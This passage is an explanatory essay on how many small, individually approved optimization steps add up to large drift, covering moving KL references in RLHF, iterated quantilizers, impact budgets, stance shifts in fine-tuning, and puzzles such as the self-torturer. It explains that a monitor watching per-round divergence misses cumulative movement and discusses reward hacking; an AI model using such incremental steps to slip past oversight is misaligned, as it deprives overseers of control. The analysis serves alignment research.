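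For small changes, KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. One proof in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the standard inequality that the divergence between two coins with chances p and q of heads is at least 2(p − q)². When both coins are nearly fair, the divergence is very close to this bound, so halving the step divides the penalty by about four. The reasoning about speeding fines therefore also applies to a KL penalty with a moving reference.

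Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, considers an agent that earns reward minus T times the KL divergence from a reference policy. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action, and the penalty discourages the agent from moving away from the reference. When T is large, the best policy lies within a distance of order 1/T of the reference. Finding it is equivalent to taking one step of natural policy gradient, a standard training method that adjusts a policy to increase reward, with a learning rate of 1/T. Ollivier keeps the reference fixed. If a developer moved it to the new policy after each round, the penalized procedure would become ordinary training at a low learning rate.

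### Ten rounds with a moving reference

The total effect of many rounds has an exact formula. Let π be the model's policy, r(y) the reward for answer y, and β the weight on the penalty. In each round training maximizes

average reward − β · KL(π, π_ref)

The best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective. It becomes β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*), and only the second part depends on π. That part is never positive, and it is zero when π equals π*. Training thus multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Researchers call this an exponential tilt.

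With a fixed reference, a second round of perfect training has nothing left to do, because the model is already at the optimum. With a moving reference, the second round tilts the result of the first. The exponents add, so after n rounds

πₙ(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( n · r(y)/β )

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The formula gives the policy that a single round with weight β/n would have produced from the original reference. A hundred rounds at a cautious weight of 1 therefore have the same effect as one round at a weight of 0.01.

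*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves this as a theorem about language models trained on rewards that a program can check. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) finds the same structure in a method for training diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images, and warns that repeatedly updating the reference "can accumulate tilt". *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also derives the equivalence, but in its experiments resetting the reference gave a higher true reward. Real training therefore does not simply follow the formula, which assumes that each round reaches its exact optimum and that the reward stays the same.

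In an example with β = 1, one answer earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. The model initially gives the rewarded answer with probability 0.001, and each round multiplies the odds of that answer by e, about 2.7.

| Round | Probability of the rewarded answer | KL from the previous round (nats) | KL from the start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.04 |
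| 5 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 6.4 |

After ten rounds, the model gives an answer 96 percent of the time that the original model gave once in a thousand tries. No round moved the model by more than 0.125 nats. This limit doesn't depend on the starting probability, because with rewards between 0 and 1, a single round can move the model by at most 1/(8β²) nats. The ten movements add up to about 0.48 nats, but the final model is 6.4 nats from the original, more than thirteen times as far. With a fixed reference, the probability of that answer would have stayed at 0.003 through all ten rounds.

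The penalty would have prevented the same change if it had been made in one step. Moving from 0.001 to 0.96 raises the average reward by less than 1 and incurs a penalty of 6.4, so no optimizer would do it at this weight. Over ten rounds, the penalties for the same gain add up to only 0.48. Raising the weight to 10 and running a hundred rounds leads to the same final policy with a total divergence of about 0.05 nats. In the ten-round run, a monitor set to go off whenever the model moved more than 0.2 nats in one round would never do so. If it measured the distance from the original model instead, it would go off in the fifth round, when the rewarded answer still had a probability of only 13 percent.

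Sampling slows this down. A model learns from the answers it produces. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* points out that training on a stored batch can shift probability among the answers in the batch but cannot add one that never came up. An answer with probability 0.001 is absent from 37 percent of batches of 1,000. But once it appears and training raises its probability, later batches will contain it more often, so a moving reference also makes rare behaviour easier to find.

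### Quantilizers

Another way to restrain an optimizer is to limit how strongly it selects. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the **quantilizer**. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a human might take, weighted by their likelihood. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the human. As q approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary maximizer, though only among actions in the base distribution.

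Quantilizers are appealing because they guarantee a limit on average harm without requiring anyone to know what could go wrong. Picking from the top tenth makes any action at most ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the quantilizer causes at most ten times as much harm on average as the base distribution does. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the factor for the top hundredth as 100. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the general bound. If an action has probability D(a) in the base distribution, picking from the top fraction q gives it a probability of at most D(a)/q.

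Carey also shows that the guarantee depends on a limit to the benefits that the utility function leaves out. Without that limit, a base distribution may look harmless on average because some actions' great hidden benefits offset others' great hidden damage, and the quantilizer may select the damaging ones. Carey tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, each with a misleading score. Ordinary optimizers exploited the score in all three, and quantilizers achieved better true results. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation in only one task, which involved a hopping robot.

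These results hold for a single round. Suppose designers then use the quantilizer's choices as the new baseline and quantilize again with the same utility function. The top tenth of the top tenth is the top hundredth of the original distribution, and a third round leaves the top thousandth. The bound on expected harm rises from 10 times the base rate to 100 and then 1,000 times. If a human would cause a catastrophe once in 10,000 actions, the bound is one in 1,000 after the first round and one in ten after the third. After a fourth round it reaches 100%, so it no longer limits the risk. The real risk reaches these worst cases only if the catastrophic actions rank near the top, but an optimizer with a flawed utility function may well rank them there.

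Selecting the top tenth moves the distribution by a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats, and three rounds move it exactly three times as far. The bound on harm is the exponential of this distance, so each round multiplies the bound by ten.

Something similar can happen even if the base distribution never moves, when the harm depends on a sequence of actions. Suppose a trader has a one in ten chance of placing a large sell order on any given day, and three such days in a row would crash the market. If the trader decides afresh each day, the chance of a crash over three days is one in 1,000. Now suppose a quantilizer chooses separately each day from the top tenth of the trader's actions by expected profit. If those actions are the sell orders, it places one every day and is certain to cause the crash. Each day's order is ten times as likely as it was with the human trader, so the three-day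 sequence is 1,000 times as likely. MIRI notes that Taylor found quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. To keep the original guarantee, designers would have to apply the quantilizer once to whole plans. They could still add up the daily bounds if each day's harm were independent of what happened on the other days.

Abram Demski, another MIRI researcher, encountered the problem while designing a system that would improve its own standards. In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, people supply an initial safe distribution of question-answering systems and a way to score them. A quantilizer picks systems from that distribution, and those systems supply the safe distribution and the scoring for the next round. Demski summarized the problem as "Quantilizers bound risk, but iteration increases risk arbitrarily."

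Demski suggested that the total risk might stay negligible if each round almost always produces better scoring. Later systems might then recognize dangers that earlier ones could only hedge against, and the risk per round might fall fast enough. For example, if the first round had a 1 percent risk and each later round halved it, the total would stay below 2 percent over any number of rounds. But he did not see how to show that the improvement would be large enough. A commenter on the post suggested requiring each new system to halve the chance of catastrophe, but the previous system would have to estimate that chance, and a single bad estimate anywhere in the chain could lead to catastrophe.

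Demski also worried that the process could go in the wrong direction. A poor scoring rule in one round selects poor systems, which then supply the next rule, and nothing in the procedure corrects this. If the first systems are good enough, each round may repair the errors of the one before. Demski calls the set of such starting points a basin of attraction. A system that leaves it may settle into values that are just as coherent but quite different.

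Keeping every new system close to the last one might help, but the same discussion shows that "close" is hard to define. Reversing a system's values would obviously be a large change, but a system might instead alter its values only slightly, so that they favour a reversal next time. One could then require that a system's successors be similar too, and their successors after them, but the distance would become harder to compute with every generation.

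### Many agents with small budgets

The steps can come from more than one optimizer. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Alexander Turner, who was developing attainable utility preservation, disagreed online about whether limiting each system's impact would prevent the outcomes that matter most.

Christiano's default picture of disaster was a world that changes faster and faster under increasingly powerful AI, while people understand less and less of it and depend on AI to get anything done. He questioned whether this would involve more impact than people intended, since they would be using AI to negotiate, design policy and manage risks, all of which are supposed to have large effects. He thought the world was more likely to drift off course over months or years than to fail suddenly, and he compared the belief that people would not let this happen to the belief that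 slow environmental disasters never happen. He thought limits on impact would be most useful in a world that had already decided not to transform itself and feared only accidents, but he did not expect such a world.

Turner replied that a solution would keep each agent from pushing the world more than a small, bounded amount in any direction. He said that with a good impact measure, several agents acting together would never have more impact than the sum of their budgets. He thought this would help slow things down, and that low-impact systems might help solve the rest of the alignment problem by answering technical questions.

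Turner's condition on the sum is the triangle inequality with agents in place of steps. It is useful because it rules out agents that look harmless individually but have a very large combined effect, though many measures don't satisfy it. For example, if two robots smash the same vase at the same moment, a measure that compares each robot with a world where only that robot did nothing assigns no impact to either, since the other would have broken the vase anyway. Even a measure that satisfies the condition only limits the total impact of a thousand agents to the sum of their thousand budgets. Capping the total also requires limiting the number of agents or how often their budgets are renewed, and a rule about individual agents does neither. The two men's claims are compatible on this point, since Turner's limits would slow the drift Christiano described but would not end it in a world that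 kept deploying new agents.

### When drift stops

Drift continues only while the push is stronger than the resistance. Resistance that grows with distance eventually stops the drift. Suppose each step adds 1 unit and resistance then removes a tenth of the distance from the start. The world moves away until the resistance equals the push, at about 10 units, and stays there. If the resistance instead removed a constant half unit per step, the world would keep drifting indefinitely at half a unit per step.

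*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) builds a pull of the growing kind into training. Each update starts from a blend of the original policy, raised to the power α, and the current one, raised to the power 1 − α:

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ π₀(y)^α · πₜ(y)^(1−α) · exp( A(y)/β )

Here A is the advantage, the amount by which an answer beats the average. In practice, training gives less weight to answers the model has already made much more likely than they were at first. If the reward stays the same, the tilt levels off as rounds are added, approaching the tilt of a single round at the original reference with weight αβ. The total drift is then finite, but it can still be large if the pull is weak. With β = 1 and α = 0.1, the rare answer in the earlier example levels off at a probability of 0.96, the same as after ten rounds without the pull. With α = 0.5, it levels off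 at 0.007.

The pull must also be towards the starting policy. *KL-Regularized Policy Iteration for Adaptive LQR* (2026) studies a controller that adds random variation to its actions to learn how a machine responds. When each round uses the current policy as the next reference, the variation dies out. The remedy is to flatten the policy before using it as a reference, by raising its probabilities to a power α below 1, which keeps the average action and widens the spread around it. Repeated rounds then approach the optimum of one fixed objective with a penalty weight of (1 − α)τ, where τ is the weight used in each round. Without flattening, α is 1 and that weight is zero, so the penalties in the individual rounds produce no lasting penalty. Flattening restores variety but keeps no record of the first policy, so the average action can still end up at whatever value is best for the objective.

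People who resist change may forget the starting point too. Suppose, as before, that the push is 1 unit per step and that resistance removes a tenth of the distance between the world and what people regard as normal. Suppose also that their idea of normal moves 1 percent of the way towards the present at each step. The gap between the world and their idea of normal grows to about 9 units and stays there, while both keep moving at 0.09 units per step. After 1,000 steps the world is about 99 units from the start, compared with 10 if people had remembered the starting point perfectly.

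Optimizers with opposing goals can cancel out each other's efforts, but only on the issues they fight over. Two lobbies may fight over the level of a tax for decades and leave it unchanged, while every compromise adds pages to the tax code and neither side objects. When nobody opposes a change, even a weak shared interest moves the steps in the same direction.

Drift also ends when there is nothing left to gain. In the ten-round example, the steps shrink after the seventh round because the rewarded answer already accounts for most of the model's output. But shrinking steps can still add up to an unlimited distance. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink toward zero, yet their total passes every limit. Where the movement stops depends on the penalty. Suppose the gain from another unit starts at 10 and falls by 1 with each unit travelled. A proportional penalty of 3 per unit stops the agent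 after 7 units, because the gain from going further no longer exceeds the penalty. A squared penalty on each step lets it approach 10, the point it would have chosen with no penalty, and a new invention that creates further gains would set it moving again.

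## What happens when the baseline moves during the training of language models

With language models, developers can measure the effects of keeping the baseline fixed or letting it move. They can save the original model, compute how far each later version has moved from it, and give both the same test. The formula for repeated tilting implies that with a moving baseline, a model can eventually go wherever the reward pushes it. We can't tell from the formula whether the model gets worse along the way, and experimental results conflict.

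### What the reference policy is for

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then fine-tune it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reference policy is usually the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. Some methods keep that reference throughout training, and others periodically replace it with a recent version of the model.

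The reward model has learned only from the kinds of answers people compared. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the KL penalty keeps the language model near the region where the reward model was trained and where the language is known to be reasonably good. Without the penalty, training can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers that exploit the reward model's errors, a failure called reward hacking. Armstrong advises avoiding ambiguous situations for a similar reason.

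A frozen reference restrains a model only if the penalty is heavy enough. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in this kind of training, describes runs in which the reward and the KL divergence from the frozen reference keep rising while scores on questions held out of training fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. It recommends a penalty weight of at least 0.001 and advises against refreshing a reference whose purpose is to preserve the original model's abilities. Refreshing would also hide the problem from a developer watching the divergence, which would return to zero.

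### Starting again or carrying on

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared the two choices over four rounds of simulated human feedback. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stood in for the human raters. In each round it labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a much smaller reward model was trained on those labels. The language model, with 410 million parameters, then trained for 6,000 steps on the smaller model's scores. Since the gold model never supplied the training reward directly, its scores showed when the language model was exploiting the smaller one.

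In one version, every round restarted from the original fine-tuned model. Gold scores improved each round, though the gains were small after the third. In another, each round continued from the previous round's model, which also became the new reference. The model's divergence from the original compounded, and it exploited its reward again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Starting each round from a blend of earlier models gave steady improvement, but less than restarting did, and the worst runs did not recover.

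This study measured displacement, and quality fell when the baseline moved. But restarting changes the starting model as well as the reference, so the experiment does not show how much of the damage came from the reference alone. Restarting also discards anything useful the model has learned, and Wolf and colleagues accept that this limits the possible gains. The reward model kept learning in both versions, because each round gave it judgments about the latest model's answers, but this was not enough to fix a language model that had already gone wrong.

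An image generator shows the effect of the reference more directly. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* uses two references, one that trails the current model and one fixed at the pretrained model. The task was to draw legible text, scored by a text-recognition program. When the moving reference followed the model quickly, the reward rose faster, but the divergence from the pretrained model became large and unstable. The images ended up as plain text on flat backgrounds, which scored well but had lost the rest of the scene.

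With a slower-moving reference and the fixed anchor, text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.92, while ImageReward, a separate measure of human preference, stayed at 0.87. A rival method with a moving reference reached 0.97 on text but scored −0.81 on ImageReward. Because the two methods differ in other ways, this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between fast and slow references. A stronger fixed anchor generally produced better-looking images but slowed learning.

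### What a fixed reference can hold back

NVIDIA's report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a small reasoning model, with 1.5 billion parameters, for about 16,000 GPU-hours. The researchers used tasks in mathematics, coding, science, logic and following instructions, and mostly rewarded answers that a program could check. As training went on, the KL penalty came to dominate the objective and the updates shrank. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, the researchers replaced the reference model with a copy of the current one. They also cleared the optimizer's state, the record of recent updates that the training algorithm uses to choose the next one.

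Extending the first run made scores on Codeforces, a set of programming problems, drop sharply, but validation scores rose again after a reset. After eight runs, benchmark scores had improved by 14.7 percent in mathematics, 13.9 percent in coding and 54.8 percent on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from better formatting, since the original model often put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets and lost marks even on simple arithmetic.

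Scores on independent tests improved when the reference model was updated during training. But each reset also cleared the optimizer's state, and the researchers changed the data and settings between some runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the new reference. The report gives the model's divergence from its current reference, but not how far it had moved in total from the original model.

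Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, trained a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters until its score on AIME 2024, a competition not used in training, peaked at step 140 and began to fall. The reward for correct answers to the training problems kept rising. They then returned to the best version, made it the reference and trained again, penalizing departures from it with various weights. Weights up to 0.1 only delayed the decline, while a weight of 1 prevented it but also stopped the model from improving. When they used the original base model as the reference, performance deteriorated rapidly.

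One reason the penalty failed is that it uses KL divergence in only one direction. Suppose the reference solves a problem by two methods, each half the time, and training makes the model use the first method 99 percent of the time. The usual penalty, KL(π, π_ref), is then 0.64 nats, and it cannot exceed 0.69 nats even if the second method disappears entirely. The reverse divergence, KL(π_ref, π), is 1.6 nats and grows without limit as the second method disappears. Huang and colleagues measured both directions and found that heavier penalties greatly reduced the usual divergence but had much less effect on the reverse. So a developer who watches only the usual measure may miss that the model has stopped doing things it used to do.

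Their remedy mixes the current model with the reference in the training objective and adds one correct answer from the reference to each group of training answers. Replacing the reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps gave higher accuracy than never replacing it. The AIME 2024 score rose from 37.1 to 43.0 percent. The researchers used that same score to choose which version to report, which inflates it. But the model also improved by 6.7 points on another mathematics competition and by 2 to 4 points on two general tests. With a different training algorithm, mathematics scores rose by 1.7 points on average, while scores on both general tests fell by 1 to 2 points. The researchers measured divergence from the best checkpoint, so the total distance from the base model is again unknown.

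In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of moving the reference, the model that training keeps the current model close to. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, and two related methods. They either replaced the reference with the current model at intervals or blended some of the current model into it at every step. Close to the original model, models trained with fixed and moving references gave answers of similar quality. Further away, models with a fixed reference got worse first, while those with a moving reference reached a higher peak in quality. At the same large distance from the original model, those with a moving reference gave better answers.

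This is the most direct evidence that displacement need not be harmful. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general assistance, periodically replacing the baseline raised the win rate of a DPO-trained model with 8 billion parameters from 18.2 to 27.7 percent, after adjusting for answer length. In one dialogue comparison, however, the blended version lost more often than it won. GPT-4 judged the answers, so the independent standard was itself a model. Gorbatovski and colleagues question how suitable such automatic judges are.

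A moving reference may help because it changes the path the model takes during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested this by keeping the original reference and dividing the penalty weight by the round number. By the tilting formula, this should match resetting the reference, but it did worse than resetting, though better than a constant penalty. The proposed explanation is that a reset keeps the model near answers that the reward model scored well in the previous round, while a weaker penalty lets it move away from the original in any direction. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, resetting less often worked better.

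*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) avoids the choice between the two kinds of reference by having the reference model make minimal corrections to the current model's answers. The constraint tightens when those answers get worse and loosens when they improve. Models trained this way received substantially higher rewards on dialogue and coding while moving far from the reference. Higher reward is weaker evidence of improvement than a better score on a separate test, because a model can also receive high rewards by exploiting the reward function.

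### Does distance predict damage?

If a model's distance from the original reliably predicted its loss of old abilities, developers could set a limit on that distance. *RL's Razor* (2025) found such a relationship in a simple task about odd and even digits. The divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot about other tasks. Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning produced the same curve, so the distance seemed to matter more than the method.

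*Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared several language models and datasets and found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, so divergence accounted for about a quarter of the variation in forgetting. Some models diverged further than others but forgot less. Divergence can still be a useful warning, but a limit set in nats would stop some harmless changes and allow some damaging ones.

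### Retraining on the outputs people select

Human choices can also move a model without any reward model. People choose the images they like and post them online, and developers train the next generator partly on what they posted. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, analysed this loop mathematically. In each round the model produces K candidates, and a person picks one, with better-liked candidates more likely to win. The next model learns from a mixture

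pₜ₊₁ = α · p_ref + (1 − α) · (the distribution of selected outputs)

where p_ref is a fixed reference distribution, such as the original model or real data, and α is its weight.

Suppose a model starts with equal shares of two styles, K is 2, and people choose the first style 51 percent of the time when they see one of each. With α = 0, the first style makes up 99 percent of the output after about 230 rounds and goes on to take over completely. If people had preferred the second style by the same margin, it would have taken over instead. Zhao and colleagues proved that training without a reference has this instability. The process settles down, but a small change in what people like can completely change where it ends.

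They also proved that the process is stable whenever α exceeds 1 − 1/K, meaning that it approaches the same limit from any starting point and that small changes in preferences have small effects on the result. This guarantee requires more than half of the training data to come from the reference with two candidates, and more than 90 percent with ten. In the example with two styles, a reference with equal shares and a weight of 0.6 holds the first style at about 50.3 percent. A weight of 0.01 holds it at about 81 percent, so the process can also be stable below the threshold. Even this small weight preserves the less popular style, because the reference reintroduces it in every round.

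The theorem concerns distances between distributions and includes no separate test of quality. People's preferences define the reward, and when a model trains only on selected outputs, the expected reward (strictly, the average of the reward's exponential) rises in every round. A world with only one style left therefore counts as an improvement by that measure.

Models can drift even without selection, because they make errors when they copy. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) studies generators that train on a mixture of fresh data and their own unselected outputs. When errors are small, the contribution of an error made m rounds ago is multiplied by (1 − α)²ᵐ, where α is the share of fresh data. After ten rounds, about 12 percent of the contribution remains with 10 percent fresh data, and about a millionth remains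 with 50 percent. In a 20-round simulation, the outputs scattered more and more with 10 percent fresh data and stayed stable with 90 percent. The study measured displacement from the true data directly, and any displacement was also a loss of quality because the model's only task was to reproduce that data.

### When a model's stances change

Opinions have no answer key, so they are closer to the original worry about settled judgment. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points during training. They collected five answers to each question and had GPT-4o classify each as supporting, neutral or opposing.

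Most of the change came early, during supervised fine-tuning. When one Llama 3 model was trained on real conversations with chatbots, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9 percent of that stage. Training the same model on a synthetic set of instructions instead made it more supportive of immigration. Developers had assembled both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them views on immigration.

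Later training on standard preference data usually changed the stances much less, though one method increased the probability of support on climate change by 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally small shifts to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers often differ in style but take the same position. They therefore built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they trained a model to prefer the supportive answers, the probability of support for immigration rose by 0.53 under DPO but did not change under PPO, an RLHF method that explicitly penalises KL divergence from the fine-tuned model. Weakening that penalty allowed larger shifts.

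A fixed reference does not guarantee stable opinions, since DPO has one and still shifted them. A third method, with no reference, shifted support by only 0.15, so the details of the training objective evidently matter too. A fixed reference also preserves the stances the model had when the developers froze it, including those it picked up by accident from the fine-tuning data.

The study measured how far stances moved during each stage, but it could not establish whether the new stances were better. In most of the other experiments, the researchers had a fixed standard to judge the changing model against. The correct answer to a competition problem stays the same however much a model changes, and NVIDIA's researchers used falling validation scores to decide when to intervene. These results show that a moving reference can work well under that kind of supervision, but not that it would work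 where people have no settled judgment to test against.

These studies also measure changes in models' outputs, which may have little to do with changes in the world. Adopting a new answer format can move a model several nats from the original without affecting anybody. If enough companies use a model, it can transform an economy even if the model never changes and its divergence from the original stays at zero.

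## Why approving every step is not approving the result

NVIDIA's researchers could step in when a model's validation scores fell. Nobody has such a score for the world as a whole, so the natural substitute is consent. The optimizer describes each change to the people affected beforehand and makes it only if they approve. Unlike a limit on distance, this lets people refuse a small change that they dislike. But a series of approved changes can still lead to a state that the people who approved the first change would reject. This may happen because nobody can tell one state from the next, because people prefer each state to the one before it yet prefer the first to the last, or because the changes alter the people who approve them.

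### Steps nobody can tell apart

If you take one grain of sand from a heap of any size, it seems you still have a heap. So if n grains make a heap, n − 1 grains do too. But if you start with 10,000 grains and apply this rule 9,995 times, you reach the false conclusion that five grains make a heap. This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap.

Most philosophers reject the rule, as Luke Elson (2016) explains in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*. Somewhere between 10,000 grains and five, a heap stops being a heap. Philosophers disagree about why nobody can point to the grain that makes the difference. Some think people's use of the word "heap" has never settled an exact boundary. Others think there is one, but people don't know where it is and perhaps can't know.

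"Looks the same as" misleads people in a similar way. Suppose a manufacturer darkens its white paint slightly every year, and each year a panel of customers confirms that the new tin matches the last one. After fifty years the paint is grey. The customers have approved fifty changes without judging any of them, because they only reported that they noticed no difference. This failure is easy to expose if somebody kept the first tin, since anyone who compares it with the latest one can see the change, and anyone who wanted white paint will object.

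### The self-torturer

Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) describes a harder case, in which the judge can go back and inspect the starting point as often as he likes. A man agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000. He can't feel any difference between one setting and the next, but he can easily feel the difference between settings that are further apart. At the start of each week he may compare as many settings as he wants, after which the dial returns to where it was. He can then either stay at that setting or move up by one and receive $10,000. He can never move down.

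If he advances every week, he reaches the top after about 19 years with $10 million. By then, as White (2017) describes the case, he is in so much pain that he would return all the money to switch the device off. He would approve each of the thousand steps but reject the result, because his preferences are circular. He prefers each setting to the one before it, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. Only his pain and his bank balance have changed along the way, and nobody has deceived him.

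Standard theories of rational choice require preferences to be transitive, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. By that standard the self-torturer is irrational. Quinn thought the theory was at fault. It seems sensible both to take $10,000 for an increase in current you can't feel and to refuse a lifetime of agony at any price.

Quinn's solution is to adopt a plan in advance. The man should first compare only settings far enough apart to feel different. If he compares every fiftieth setting and likes 150 best, he should advance to 150 and stop. When he gets there he will want to take one more step, but he knew from the start that he would, so the wish gives him no new reason to change the plan. On Quinn's view, a reasonable plan still binds him if he correctly foresaw everything relevant when he made it, including his later preferences.

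White calls plans of this kind the most common solution but considers them incomplete. They depend on a choice of filter, and nothing in the puzzle favors one filter over another. Someone who compares only every sixtieth setting can't choose 150 and may settle on 180 instead. The plans also don't explain why, at 150, the man should follow a decision he made in comfort rather than his present preference, when he won't feel any difference from the next turn.

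### Is there a mistake in any single turn?

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, defend the standard theory by denying that adjacent settings are really alike for the man. In their version, he tries the settings many times in different orders and describes each experience as "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. Since the bottom and top of the dial get different descriptions, how often he uses each description must change somewhere in between. At one setting he might say "moderately painful" 3.7 percent of the time, and at the next 4 percent. He can't feel that difference on any one occasion, but his record is evidence that the higher setting hurts more on average. Once he counts the average pain each turn adds, at some point another $10,000 no longer makes up for it.

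In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that this is enough. The man may care only about how he feels at the moment, and not about how he would describe the settings on other occasions. They also think the puzzle arises even when he can detect each step, because most people would accept a barely noticeable increase in pain for a large sum ($100,000 in their version) but would still choose poverty over permanent agony.

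Their best example replaces pain with risk. Suppose each cigarette independently carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a fatal cancer. After 100,000 cigarettes, or about 14 years at twenty a day, the total risk is about 63 percent. A smoker might accept the risk of any one cigarette but not the risk of all of them. Standard theory, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, rules this out. If the pleasure of one cigarette outweighs its risk, 100,000 times that pleasure must outweigh the total risk, which is less than 100,000 times as great. A consistent smoker whose tastes never change should therefore never start or never stop. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this hard to believe, since someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then gives up seems reasonable.

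A defender of the standard theory can answer that people are bad at judging a one-in-100,000 risk. They treat it as zero, and when they do this 100,000 times they ignore a large total risk. On this view, people should trust their judgment of the total and correct their judgment of the single cigarette. That seems right for measurable risks, but less obviously right for the self-torturer, who has no harm to add up except one he can't feel.

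Tenenbaum and Raffman would keep both judgments. They propose a principle called **Non-Segmentation**: a rational self-torturer must stop before the last setting, but he could accept any single turn offered in isolation. For example, Barry has chronic back pain, as bad as the pain at some late setting on the dial. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. Few people would tell him to refuse, even if they would tell a self-torturer in the same pain to stop.

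The difference is that the self-torturer knows each of his choices is one of a series. Tenenbaum and Raffman call avoiding a life of pain a vague project, meaning that no single action completes or ruins it. Writing a book is another, since you can take this afternoon off and still finish, but you can't take every afternoon off. Such a project requires you to do enough overall, and permits you to work on it even when something else looks better at the moment. The self-torturer must therefore stop before it is too late, and at many settings he may stop even though he would rather have the next $10,000.

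They contrast him with an **amnesiac self-torturer**, who forgets each turn after making it. He thinks his pain comes from an accident, and he has no reason to expect another offer. Taking the money is reasonable each time, yet he ends up in agony. A review process that starts from the present state and considers one proposal at a time puts sensible people in the same position, because however careful they are, they never see the whole series. It makes little difference here who is right about the single turn, since everyone in the dispute agrees that someone who accepts every turn has gone wrong.

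Quinn's character at least always knows which of two neighbouring settings he prefers. People without settled judgment may be unable to rank their options, and they can then end up with something worse than they could have had, even though they never chose an option they considered worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* illustrates this with Abraham, whom God has told to sacrifice his son Isaac. If Abraham refuses at once, he keeps both his son and his son's trust. If he sets out, he must choose again at the foot of the mountain, and by then turning back will save Isaac but not the trust between them. If Abraham can't rank obedience to God against his son's life, he can defend setting out, because it may lead to obedience, which he doesn't consider worse than refusing. He can also defend turning back later. But if he does both, he loses Isaac's trust, which he would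 have kept by staying at home.

### When the steps change the judge

The self-torturer at setting 1,000 wants to go back, so asking him would reveal that something went wrong. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (Scott Alexander, 2012) describes a case where asking would not help. Gandhi, a pacifist, refuses $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He is then offered $1 million to take a pill that would make him 1 percent less reluctant to murder. He accepts, because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and the money could save lives.

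Gandhi might decide to take five pills and stop at 95 percent of his original pacifism. But the Gandhi who then decides whether to take a sixth pill is already less pacifist. He doesn't want to become a murderer either, but 90 percent seems acceptable to him. If every version of Gandhi accepts becoming five points less pacifist, twenty versions in a row will each take five pills. By the end, Gandhi has $100 million and no longer objects to murder. He doesn't want his old character back, because the pills have removed his reason for wanting it.

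Gandhi's best chance of stopping at five pills would be to bind himself to that limit before taking any. Alexander thinks real slopes resemble Gandhi's when changing a rule also changes people's opinions about how the rules should change. He suspects the Catholic Church reasons this way about tradition, expecting that people who see it give up one practice will lose respect for tradition and want it to give up more.

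Gandhi takes the pills for the money. In a 2013 post, Armstrong described a series of selves who change because of their own ideals. His target was coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought better and were more the people they wished to be. Armstrong imagines what might happen if an AI extrapolated him:

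1. Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic and to value other people more.
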